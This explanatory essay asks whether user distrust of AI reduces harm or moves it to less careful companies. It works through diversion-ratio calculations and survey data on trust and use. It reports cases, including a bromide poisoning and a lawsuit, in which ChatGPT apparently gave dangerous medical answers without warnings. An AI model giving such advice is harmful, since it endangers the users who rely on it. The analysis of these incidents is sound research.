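# Does user distrust slow unsafe AI deployment, or shift it to less careful companies?

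## What it would mean for distrust to slow AI or merely move it

User distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief among current or potential users of an AI product that it could harm them or others. Distrust can slow the spread of unsafe AI if it leads people to use dangerous systems less, or leads companies to make their products safer to keep users. But if people leave one company for a less careful one, distrust only moves the danger. Researchers and AI companies disagree about which outcome is more common.

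A medical case shows the choices involved. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months eating sodium bromide, ordered online, instead of table salt. He then came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him. His bromide level was more than two hundred times the upper limit of normal. He hallucinated, tried to escape, and stayed in the hospital for three weeks. His doctors never saw his chat log, so they cannot say what ChatGPT told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. In response to a query for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pointed to its terms of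 use, which tell people not to substitute the output for professional advice.

A woman who has been asking ChatGPT about her own diet and medicines may read about him and give up on chatbots, asking a pharmacist instead. She may move to a rival that handles medical questions more carefully, or to one that handles them less carefully, perhaps because it is free or answers without lecturing her. Or she may keep using ChatGPT as before. If she leaves, OpenAI loses a customer wherever she goes, but her own risk depends a great deal on what she uses instead.

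She could also keep the chatbot and start looking up every answer that matters. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often, and they criticize earlier models for equating trust with adoption. By their definition, her distrust has risen although her use has not fallen. If her checks catch errors, she is safer, but a count of ChatGPT's subscribers would not reflect the change.

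### Terms

*Deployment* means putting an AI system into use by customers, firms or governments, not building it. The *hazard* of a product is its expected harm per use, including harm to people other than the user. Total harm depends on how much people use each product and on each product's hazard, so distrust can reduce total harm by changing either. The *company response* is a reduction in hazard that a company makes to its product because it fears losing customers.

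A *less careful actor* is a provider whose system causes more expected harm per use than the system it replaces, whatever the provider's reputation. A well-regarded laboratory can therefore be a less careful actor, while a start-up with no safety staff is not one if its chatbot simply declines medical questions.

The *outside option* is what people do if they use no product in the market, such as doing the task themselves. For the woman, it might be the pharmacist, a library book or guesswork. It has its own hazards. The doctors in the bromide case mention other recent poisonings from dietary supplements, sedatives and too much of a common cough medicine. The *diversion ratio* is the share of a product's lost use that goes to a particular alternative. If ten people leave a chatbot and three of them switch to one rival, that rival's ratio is 0.3.

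*Calibrated distrust* rises and falls with how dangerous a system is, so that people rely less on more dangerous systems. In practice, people trust systems both too much and too little. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice, or treating its lack of a warning as reassurance, when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The man who ate bromide may be an example, but nobody can be sure without the chat log. *Algorithm aversion* is avoiding an algorithm that outperforms people, typically after seeing it err. The woman would be showing it if ChatGPT's answers about her medicines were better than the human advice she turned to instead.

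How well a user can calibrate her trust depends partly on the *monitoring cost*, the time, money or skill she needs to check whether a system is safe. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), a game-theoretic study of trust, this corresponds to the cost of auditing an AI system. The cost varies widely by task. Anyone can look up one chemical in a minute, but checking a model that writes software for a hospital takes specialists.

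### Distrust of a product, of a company and of AI

People may distrust one product, the company that makes it, or AI in general, and what they distrust affects what they use instead. Someone who distrusts a single product may switch to another from the same company, which then loses little. A product can also change while keeping its name. The doctors thought their patient had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but by the time they published, in August 2025, OpenAI was offering newer models through the same chatbot. A reader who avoided ChatGPT because of the case was avoiding a different system from the one the man had used, and possibly a safer one.

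When an AI company's failure makes customers distrust it and switch to its rivals, the rivals' gain is called the *switching effect*. The same failure can also make people distrust the whole industry, and the rivals' resulting loss is called *spillover*. When both happen, a rival's sales figures show only the difference between the gain and the loss.

General distrust is the kind most likely to make people leave the market altogether. But it does not distinguish between systems, so it is almost bound to be poorly calibrated to how safe each one is. A company that has spent heavily on safety loses customers along with one that has spent nothing, so it has less reason to spend again.

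### Three kinds of harm

Distrust has its most direct effect on harm to the user, because the person at risk also decides whether to keep using the AI. The bromide case is one example of such harm. Another is alleged in a lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, brought in July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. OpenAI replies that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. Other users can respond to the allegation by taking their symptoms to a doctor, without waiting for a court to rule on it.

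AI products can harm people who never chose to use them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives the example of software that assesses the risk posed by people awaiting trial. The software's biases are more likely to hurt the accused than the institution that bought it. The vendor loses no sales when the accused distrust the software, because they are not its customers.

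Users' distrust protects bystanders more when both face the same danger. Askell and colleagues also mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A driver who refuses such a car for her own safety also protects pedestrians. This doesn't hold for sexual images generated without the consent of the people depicted. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses these images as an example of harm to victims that isn't reflected in the cost of developing the product. The person generating the images is getting what he wants, so he has no reason to distrust the system. If a careful company blocks the images, he has a reason to look for one that doesn't.

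An AI system can also cause harm before any customer uses it. The catastrophic risks listed in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) include unauthorized access to advanced models and the use of such models to develop still more dangerous ones, neither of which requires a product on sale. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and a boycott of the public product does not switch those off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, but customers see very little of this.

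Investors also pay for much of AI's expansion before the revenue arrives. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Consumers still matter because developers must eventually earn a profit on that spending, and Mills reports that this includes keeping customers from leaving for cheaper open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). But an investor in the industry as a whole has little reason to spend less when people only switch from one AI company to another. Distrust would have to reduce the revenue that investors expect from the whole market for long enough that they noticed.

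### Two positions

Some people think distrust makes companies more careful because customers reward safety. Askell and colleagues explain the reasoning, which comes from the economics of product safety. Suppose a company knows how safe its product is, and its customers know too, either before release or from the harm they observe afterwards. If those customers prefer safer products and act on that preference, they will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it than for a safer one. Its maker will also lose reputation and may face lawsuits and burdensome regulation. Safety is therefore profitable for a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy in similar terms. The company aims to succeed commercially while building carefully, so that AI companies compete on safety in a "race to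 the top".

Askell and colleagues do not think AI meets these conditions very well. Most customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot evaluate aviation software, and the developers may misjudge it themselves. Waiting to see which products cause harm is a poor plan when the harm is irreversible or catastrophic, and customers have little reason to punish a company for harming strangers. If progress came in sudden leaps, one system might also give a company such a large lead that market feedback hardly mattered to it. Their account is therefore best read as a list of conditions that must hold before distrust can discipline companies.

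The rival view is that caution loses business. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to "less-cautious competitors". Askell and colleagues describe how this pressure can spread, and game theorists have modeled the same process. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if none had cut, but with riskier systems.

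Anthropic gave this reasoning for a decision of its own in February 2026. Its original safety policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge, partly because competitors had made no such commitment and were pressing on. PC Gamer quoted a passage from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) which argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company had an obvious interest in freeing itself from the pledge, so the statement is weak evidence that a pause would have made the world less safe. But it suggests that even a company known for its emphasis on safety did not count on customers' approval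 to make up for the time lost to a pause.

The two views are partly compatible. Customers may punish a company for an injury in the news without rewarding it for six months of testing that prevented one. Felstead allows that there may be a profit motive for safety where the market or the threat of regulation demands it, but worries that competition will distort that motive. Amodei describes a race to the top but warns in the same essay that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with the warning but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all.

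The dispute is over whether customers can see differences in safety, and whether they care about them more than about price, speed and capability. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them. If they are right, courts and regulators may be responsible for much of the safety in an industry where customers appear to be enforcing it.

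### The questions in order

Judging a particular case means answering six questions. The first four are about what happens to AI use, step by step, once people become distrustful, and each is hard to answer without answering the ones before it.

1. Does distrust change use? People can tell a pollster that they distrust AI and open a chatbot an hour later. An opinion survey is not a record of behavior.
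2. Does distrust fall on the right systems? People may avoid the product they have read about while a more dangerous one escapes notice. Distrust then reduces use without reducing much of the harm.
3. Where does the use go? A company's falling subscriber count shows that people left. It does not show whether they went to a pharmacist, a safer chatbot or a worse one.
4. Does the whole industry shrink? Rivals may gain from a failure or suffer with the company that failed, and new users may replace the ones who quit. Even a real contraction helps only if the outside option is less harmful than the AI it replaces.
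5. Do companies become safer? A company may act because it fears departures that have not happened yet, so steady use does not settle this. Nor does an announcement of new safeguards, unless the hazard of the product actually falls.
6. Who besides consumers can stop a deployment? Corporate buyers, insurers, governments and voters can act where users have no reason to, as with the man generating images. For systems that a company builds and never sells, consumers have almost no direct hold, and it is governments and investors who might.

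## How to calculate whether harm falls or moves

The answers to the first five questions each form part of one calculation. Total harm is each product's use multiplied by its hazard, summed across all the products people could use, counting the outside option as a product.

Suppose first that product A loses L uses while every hazard stays the same. Each of those uses used to carry A's hazard and now carries the hazard of whatever replaced it, so the movement changes harm by:

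L × (average hazard of the alternatives − A's hazard)

The average weights each alternative by its diversion ratio. The ratios must add up to one because every lost use goes to some alternative, including leaving the task undone.

Suppose company A has 1,000,000 uses a month and causes one incident per 1,000 uses, for a total of 1,000 incidents. After a scandal it loses 100,000 of those uses, so it causes 100 fewer incidents. Rival B picks up 80,000 of the lost uses, and the other 20,000 go to a harmless alternative. If B causes incidents at half A's rate, its new uses add 40 incidents, and the total falls by 60. If B's rate is twice A's, they add 160, and the total rises by 60.

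Harm stays the same when B's hazard is 1.25 times A's, because 80,000 uses at that rate cause the same 100 incidents. This break-even ratio is above 1 because a fifth of the lost uses go somewhere harmless. People seldom know either hazard exactly, but they only have to judge whether B is more than 1.25 times as dangerous as A.

Market shares cannot show whether total harm fell or rose. Suppose B had 800,000 uses before the scandal, and people did another 200,000 such tasks without AI. Afterwards, A's share of AI use has dropped from 56% to 51%, and total AI use has shrunk by about 1%. Those figures are the same whether harm has fallen by 60 incidents or risen by 60. Treating market share as a measure of harm is a common error, and it is easy to spot because the argument includes customer counts but no hazards.

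The 100,000 is the gap between A's actual use and what its use would have been without the distrust. In a growing market, that gap can be large even while A's total use rises. The number of uses A loses can also differ from the number of users it loses. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and found that about 43% deliberately send different tasks to different platforms. One of these users can take her medical questions elsewhere and still count as A's customer.

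The uses that leave A may also differ from the average. If cautious people leave first, and their uses of A caused only half as many incidents as the average, their departure removes 50 incidents from A instead of 100. If they are just as careful with B, the net effect of the move is also halved. A's incident rate rises to about 1.06 per 1,000 among the people who stay, even though the product has not changed.

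### When the outside option is dangerous

It is generous to assume that no harm results when people stop using A without switching to the rival. Suppose the 20,000 uses were questions about medicines, and the people who stopped asking A now guess. If guessing causes three incidents per 1,000 tasks, it adds 60 incidents. These cancel the whole reduction in harm if the rival is half as hazardous as A. If the rival is twice as hazardous, harm rises by 120 incidents in total.

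The outside option's hazard also changes the break-even point. B's break-even hazard is A's hazard, minus the outside option's hazard times its diversion ratio, all divided by B's diversion ratio. If guessing has a hazard of three per 1,000, B must be no more than half as hazardous as A to keep total harm from rising. At five per 1,000, B would have to be perfectly safe just to keep total harm level.

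Leaving out the outside option causes a different error. An analyst who looks only at AI companies will assume that all 100,000 lost uses go to B. If B is 1.2 times as hazardous as A, this gives 20 extra incidents, whereas the correct figure with a harmless outside option is four fewer. If the diversion ratios for AI products alone add up to one, the analyst may have left out the outside option.

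### When companies change their products

So far each hazard has stayed fixed. Now let A respond to the scandal by cutting its own hazard by 10%, from 1 to 0.9 incidents per 1,000 uses. It still has 900,000 uses, so the cut removes 90 incidents, more than the movement added or removed in either of the original cases. (Why a company might do this is a question for the economic models discussed later.)

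| Change in incidents | A's hazard unchanged | A cuts its hazard by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B half as hazardous, outside option harmless | −60 | −150 |
| B twice as hazardous, outside option harmless | +60 | −30 |
| B half as hazardous, outside option at 3 per 1,000 | 0 | −90 |
| B twice as hazardous, outside option at 3 per 1,000 | +120 | +30 |

The response matters so much because A keeps nine uses for every one it loses. In the second row, a cut of less than 7% would be enough to cancel the harm done by people moving to B. Counting only the customers who move can therefore give the wrong answer about whether total harm rises or falls. This error is common in claims that distrust "only" helps careless rivals.

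B may react too. If it concludes that its new customers don't care about safety and trims its testing, its hazard might rise by 5%, from 2 to 2.1 incidents per 1,000 uses. Over the 880,000 uses B now has, that would add 88 incidents, and the second row would go from 30 fewer incidents to 58 more. A might also cut corners to win people back. The count should include every company whose behavior the distrust has changed, and should apply each change in hazard to all the uses that company has afterwards.

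### Estimating where the lost use goes

Economists have studied diversion ratios closely because competition authorities use them to judge mergers. If many of the customers who leave one company would go to the company it wants to buy, the merged firm has more room to raise prices. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) shows that no pair of products has a single ratio. Each person's ranking of alternatives is the same whatever makes her leave, but a price rise, a fall in quality and a closure drive out different people, so the diversion ratio, which is an average over those who leave, differs too.

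The simplest method is to ask people for their second choice. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asks shoppers where they would go if their store closed, because it has trouble finding enough people who would leave over a price rise. The estimate is then the share who name each alternative. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) uses an experiment in which people choose one book and then another, and calculates what share of those who chose book A first chose book B second. Zou's survey similarly asks AI users which platform they turn to when their main one is unavailable.

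Some software developers record their second choice of AI model in advance. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models and lets them name a fallback for a model they use.

All these measures have a weakness when used to study distrust, because a closure or an outage forces out everybody, including people who trust the product completely. It shows where A's average user would go, but users who leave after a scandal may want something else. A better survey would question people who have actually left, or ask users where they would take a particular task if they stopped trusting A with it.

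Natural experiments avoid relying on what people say. Researchers look for an event that removes or spoils one product but leaves the others alone, then divide each rival's gain by that product's loss. Conlon and Mortimer mention hospitals closed by natural disasters. Animal Charity Evaluators' review of media effects on food demand describes an example closer to distrust, a 2008 California ballot measure against keeping hens in battery cages. The economist Lusk compared egg sales around San Francisco, where the main newspaper covered the measure, with sales around Dallas, where the main newspaper did not. By the model's estimate, each extra article cut weekly demand for conventional eggs by about 4,700, and raised demand for cage-free eggs by 2,100 and organic eggs by 1,400. Total spending on eggs did not fall, but the calculation holds that spending fixed, so it is weak evidence of how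 many people gave up eggs. It also covers only one unusual campaign, during which other news outlets were probably reporting the same story.

Without a survey or experiment, analysts often assume that lost use spreads across the alternatives in proportion to their shares. This rule follows from the plain logit model, a simple, standard model of how people choose among products. B's ratio is its share divided by the combined share of everything except A. In the example, A has 50% of tasks, B has 40% and the outside option has 10%, so B gets 40/50 of the lost uses, the 80% assumed earlier.

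The rule assumes that people leaving A have the same tastes as people who never chose it. That is a poor assumption when distrust is aimed at one trait, because the people who leave are those who care most about that trait, and they will look for a product without it. In the egg study, shops sold conventional, cage-free and organic eggs, as well as other special types, such as omega-3 eggs, that had nothing to do with how the hens lived. Under the share rule, these other types should have gained from the bad publicity about conventional eggs, but in the model they lose about 500 a week for each article.

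Using shares for the wrong task can mislead just as badly. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT is the main assistant for 58% of users and Anthropic's Claude for 7%, so under the rule Claude would gain about 17% of what ChatGPT loses to other assistants. For coding alone, ChatGPT has 39% and Claude 33%, so Claude would gain 54%.

Conlon and Mortimer's results for American car sales show how much can depend on such choices. When a small price rise puts buyers off a particular car, about 20% of them buy no car. The figure is about 15% when the car's quality drops slightly or it is taken off the market. The difference arises because the price rise drives away more low-income buyers, who are more likely to go without a car. That difference is modest, but when Conlon and Mortimer's model assumed that all buyers care equally about price, the 20% became 89%. In the running example, with B twice as hazardous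 as A and the outside option harmless, harm rises by 60 incidents at 20% and falls by 78 at 89%.

The result also depends on the assumed size of the market. When Conlon and Mortimer tripled the number of servings a household might eat in simulated cereal data, as if cereal were an option at lunch and dinner, the share of lost sales that went to no other cereal rose from 33% to 78%. AI has the same problem, because nobody has counted the tasks people might have given to a chatbot but didn't.

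Conlon and Mortimer make two assumptions that are safe for prices but doubtful for distrust. The first is that a price rise at A does not change how much anyone likes B, but news of a failure at A may well make people doubt B too. The second is that everybody dislikes the change at A. A report that A's chatbot will answer anything may put off some users and attract others, and then A's net loss does not show how many users left and how many joined.

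A diversion ratio can exceed one when people rethink the whole market. In *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026), gathering information about products takes effort, and a price change leads consumers to reconsider what to find out as well as what to buy. The model's average diversion ratio to the outside option is 1.388, compared with 0.941 in a plain logit model. A ratio above one means that the product's rivals lose customers too. If A lost 100,000 uses at that ratio, B would lose another 38,800, and if B were twice as hazardous as A, harm would fall by about 178 incidents. This figure is not a forecast for an AI scandal, because the ratio comes from price changes and the ratios for particular pairs of products are unstable. But the model shows that an analyst should not force every rival's ratio to be positive when spillover is possible.

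### When lower prices bring users back

When users leave the market, lower prices may offset part of the fall in use. If fewer people want a product, sellers cut the price, which attracts buyers who had been holding back.

The derivation, which *Equilibrium Displacement Models*, a set of university course notes, sets out step by step, needs two elasticities. The supply elasticity, e, is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1%. The absolute demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which buyers cut purchases in response to the same rise. Suppose distrust reduces demand by S percent at the old price. For sales to equal purchases again, the price must fall by S/(e + d) percent. Output falls by e times that amount, so the fraction of the original fall that remains is:

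e / (e + d)

Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* reaches the same formula from a diagram of supply and demand. The group's media review applies it to American pork, with a supply elasticity of 0.99 and a demand elasticity of 0.636. This gives a fraction of 0.61, so a 2.65% fall in demand reduces the amount supplied by 1.61%. The group warns that published elasticities vary widely. If AI had the same elasticities as pork, the loss of 20,000 uses in the running example would lead to a lasting fall of about 12,200 uses across the market.

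The AI market probably doesn't respond to losing a customer the way the pork market does. A free chatbot has no price to cut, so one person leaving doesn't make it cheaper for anyone else. The company could loosen its usage limits or speed up its answers, which would work somewhat like a price cut, but an elasticity measured on prices doesn't cover that. Where investors subsidize a paid service, its price may depend more on how fast the company wants to grow than on the cost of serving one more user.

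The supply side is just as uncertain. *misapplied economics and overwrought estimates*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the formula assumes an industry's costs rise as it grows. A larger population, for example, need not raise the long-run price of haircuts. If long-run costs are constant, the price should not fall when demand does, and use falls one for one with demand.

A shortage of computing power has the opposite effect. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, links the shortage to OpenAI's pricing. When a company is already turning work away, other customers can replace those who leave, so total use hardly falls.

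There is little evidence on the demand side. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, finds that a model priced 10% lower has only about 0.5–0.7% more use. Taken at face value, this means price cuts would win back few users. But the study compares different models, and better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price.

Because so little is known about how much of the departing users' place is taken by others, it is safer to calculate both extremes than to borrow a fraction from another market. If nobody replaces the departing users, the results in the table stand. If A was short of capacity, and people who had been doing without it and causing no harm take up all 100,000 uses, A again causes 100 incidents. Total harm then rises by 40 incidents even when B is half as hazardous as A, provided B has room for its new customers.

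## Do people who say they distrust AI use it less?

Opinion polls show widespread unease about AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Pew Research Center survey that February, 63% of 5,119 adults said AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

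Yet 49% of the people in Pew's survey use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. The real rise may be larger, because in 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which counts anyone who tried ChatGPT once, and in 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one.

Asking people whether AI is moving too fast is a poor test of whether they trust the products. A translator who thinks AI is moving too fast because it threatens her job may use it every day because of that threat. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group in Pew's survey, and they are also more likely than older adults to expect AI to be bad for society.

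The link is much stronger when the question is about trust. In November 2025 the research organization NORC asked 1,090 US adults how much they trust "the information provided by AI". According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use AI in their personal lives. Given the size of each group, these figures imply that about 85% of the people who trusted AI's information used AI at least occasionally, as did about 40% of those who didn't trust it.

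People who say they distrust AI do use it less, but a large minority of them use it anyway. The same is true outside the United States. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, found that 66% of respondents used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

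Distrust may explain only part of the 45-point gap in the NORC figures. Using AI may itself build trust, because people who find it helpful keep using it and the rest stop. A third factor may also affect both trust and use. In NORC's survey, 61% of college graduates trusted AI's information and 78% used AI, compared with 41% and 50% of people with no education beyond high school. Graduates may use AI more because those with desk jobs have more documents to summarize, in which case making everyone trust AI would not give other people a use for it.

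### Why people use AI they distrust

The simplest reason people use AI despite distrusting it is that it is useful enough to outweigh their doubts. To measure how useful, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimate that users would need $124.50 on average, but that half would accept about $11. The average is higher because a minority would need far more, including the 12% who refused even $500.

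If these answers are right, a fairly small worry could put off the typical user, while some heavy users would tolerate a lot. But the offers were hypothetical and covered every AI tool at once. A user loses much less by leaving one chatbot if another does the same job, so the study cannot show how easily a scandal would make people switch. People can also come to value AI more while liking it less. The median has risen from below $4 in July 2025, yet Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years.

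Other people distrust AI but still use it and check its output. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys software developers every year. In 2025, 84% of them used AI tools or planned to, but only 29% trusted the output to be accurate, down from 40% a year earlier, according to the company's *What the AI trust gap means for enterprise SaaS*. (The same article also puts trust at 33%, with 46% actively distrusting the output.) Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 79% already used AI. The company's explanation is that AI saves time on routine code and documentation, but its mistakes look plausible. Developers who have fallen for a few of them start checking the output closely, which uses up some of the time saved.

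Developers seem to choose which tasks to use AI for based on how far they trust it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked roughly 14,300 people how far they trust AI's output in their work. It found that 48% trusted it when they could easily verify it, 16% for low-risk tasks only, and 7% for many tasks, including important decisions. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, and 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Company rules may explain part of that difference.

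Some employees have little choice about using AI. Someone whose manager expects AI-assisted work may distrust the tool and still use it every day. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Zou found that 20% of Microsoft Copilot users have a plan paid for by an employer or school, while 8% pay for it themselves. These figures don't separate willing users from reluctant ones, so it is hard to say how common reluctant use is.

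Other people keep paying out of inertia. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment-card records to study what happens when a bank replaces a subscriber's card. Subscribers then have to enter new details to keep the service, and cancellations jump. Many had evidently been paying for something they did not want enough to renew. The economists estimate that this inattention raises sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. An AI company's subscriptions could therefore hold up for months after a scandal, and some of the remaining subscribers may have stopped using the product. But only about a quarter of the users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had a paid subscription, and the rest can leave without canceling anything.

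### What users know, and what they would pay for privacy

People may also keep using AI because they do not know about the practices that would worry them. The most detailed evidence on this is a June 2026 survey of 1,999 users by Zou, who works at Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversation data. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on what they type, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

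Zou then counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as deleting their history, using temporary chats or paying for more privacy. With other traits held constant, people who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more steps than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps. Zou concludes that a lack of knowledge, rather than a lack of concern, keeps people from protecting themselves.

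That goes a little too far, because moving from the lowest level of concern to the highest would add about 0.67 steps, twice as much as knowing the policy. Concern predicts little in practice partly because most users are already near the top of the scale. Worried people may also look up the policy because they are worried, in which case concern causes some of the effect Zou credits to knowledge. The traits in her model together explain only 18% of the variation in what people do, so neither concern nor knowledge of the policy predicts a given user's behavior well.

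She also estimated what privacy is worth to users. Each person made six choices between two imaginary plans and could take neither. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether staff review conversations, whether the company trains on them, and whether answers include sponsored content.

| Feature | Estimated value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
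| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

People would rather have their chats used to train software than read by a stranger. The value they placed on avoiding human review rose to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks.

These are prices for privacy and shouldn't be quoted as the value users place on safety. A chatbot could keep a conversation private and still give dangerous advice, such as recommending sodium bromide. Privacy can also conflict with safety, because a human reviewer might notice a dangerous answer. The estimates exclude cases in which people took neither plan, so they describe how users choose between AI products but can't show how many would rather go without AI than give up their privacy.

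### Where distrust does reduce use

Distrust probably has its largest effect on people who have never started using AI. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 51% of US adults said they don't use chatbots. Asked about five possible reasons, 45% of these non-users said distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major one, and 54% said the same about how companies would use their personal information. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. The non-users who gave distrust of accuracy as a major reason make up about 23% of all US adults, and companies' cancellation figures don't include them.

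Some of them might not use chatbots even if they trusted them. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%, and people could give several reasons. A list can also suggest reasons that people would not have thought of. Inflection AI's *Taking no seriously* describes a survey of 101 non-users, who first gave their reasons in their own words. One said they were good with technology and didn't need a language model for anything they did in a day. They all then saw a list of 25 reasons and agreed with 6.2 on average. Environmental damage was the most common, at 62%, and distrust of AI companies was also near the top. The sample is small and Inflection is an AI company, but the same problem applies to Pew's list. A person can sincerely agree that chatbots are inaccurate when her real reason for not using one is that she has nothing to ask it.

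People who use AI may still avoid it for certain tasks, which a count of monthly users would not show. Zou asked users why they decline AI for each of six kinds of task. Distrust was the main reason they declined it for companionship, and worry about data was the main reason for personal advice. People who declined it for creative work mostly preferred to do the work themselves. For information, coding and work tasks, the main reason was cost.

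Nor do people's refusals necessarily cover the riskiest tasks. In Pew's survey 42% of chatbot users get medical advice from them.

### How to misread a change in trust

Average trust among users can fall without anyone becoming more distrustful. Enthusiasts usually adopt a technology first, and the people who join later may be warier. According to Stack Overflow, 62% of developers used AI tools in 2024 and 79% did in 2025. If the 40% trust figure for 2024 applied to users, about 25 of every 100 developers both used AI and trusted it that year. If all 25 still trusted it in 2025 and none of the 17 new users did, trust among users would have fallen from 40% to 31%.

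The reported figure was 29%, so newcomers could in principle account for most of the fall, but they probably account for much less because some of them surely trusted AI. Different developers also answer the survey each year. To find out, Stack Overflow would have to follow people who were already using AI in 2024 and compare their answers a year later. Pew's polls have less of this problem when they ask all adults a question, whether or not they use AI.

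A reported rise in trust can be just as misleading. Stack Overflow announced that 87% of developers had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but it had changed the question. The 2025 figure covers developers who trusted the output to be accurate, while the 87% includes those who trust it only for low-risk tasks or only when they can check it. A developer who trusts only output she has tested could count as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026 without changing her opinion.

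The 2026 survey also changed how it counted users. It asked about AI "in your role at work", where earlier surveys had asked about the "development process", and it defined professional developers differently (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Stack Overflow recruits volunteers mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so the survey may miss developers who have left the site for a chatbot.

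Even a simple label for a task can make surveys hard to compare. About a third of the users in Zou's survey turn to AI for companionship, compared with 8% of chatbot users in Pew's. A difference that large suggests the two surveys are counting different things, and an analyst who treated the results as figures for successive years would see a trend that did not exist.

### Better measurements

Pollsters could learn more by asking about a particular product and a recent decision, for example, "In the past month, did you decide against using ChatGPT for something because you didn't trust it? What did you do instead?" The answers would give a rough count of lost uses and some idea of what replaced them. Records of actual use would be better, because people forget and rationalize. Researchers could ask volunteers to share their usage logs, sorted by task and product, and track the same people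 before and after a widely reported failure.

People who read about an AI product's failure may differ from those who missed it. To deal with this, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of users an accurate account of the failure, then compare how much each half used the product over the following months. The difference would be an estimate of the use lost because of the news. The researchers would also need to track use of rival products, to distinguish users who switched from those who cut back on AI altogether.

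To measure how much people value AI, researchers could carry out some of their offers, paying people to give up their chatbots for a month and checking that they did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues want later work to test their estimates against actual behavior. Zou suggests watching what users do when a company launches a privacy feature or changes its prices.

Any of these studies should also record how often people check what the AI tells them, since distrust can increase checking without reducing use.

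## Can users tell a safe system from an unsafe one?

When distrust leads people to use less AI, it favors safer systems only if they cut back more on dangerous ones. That depends on how well they can tell the two apart.

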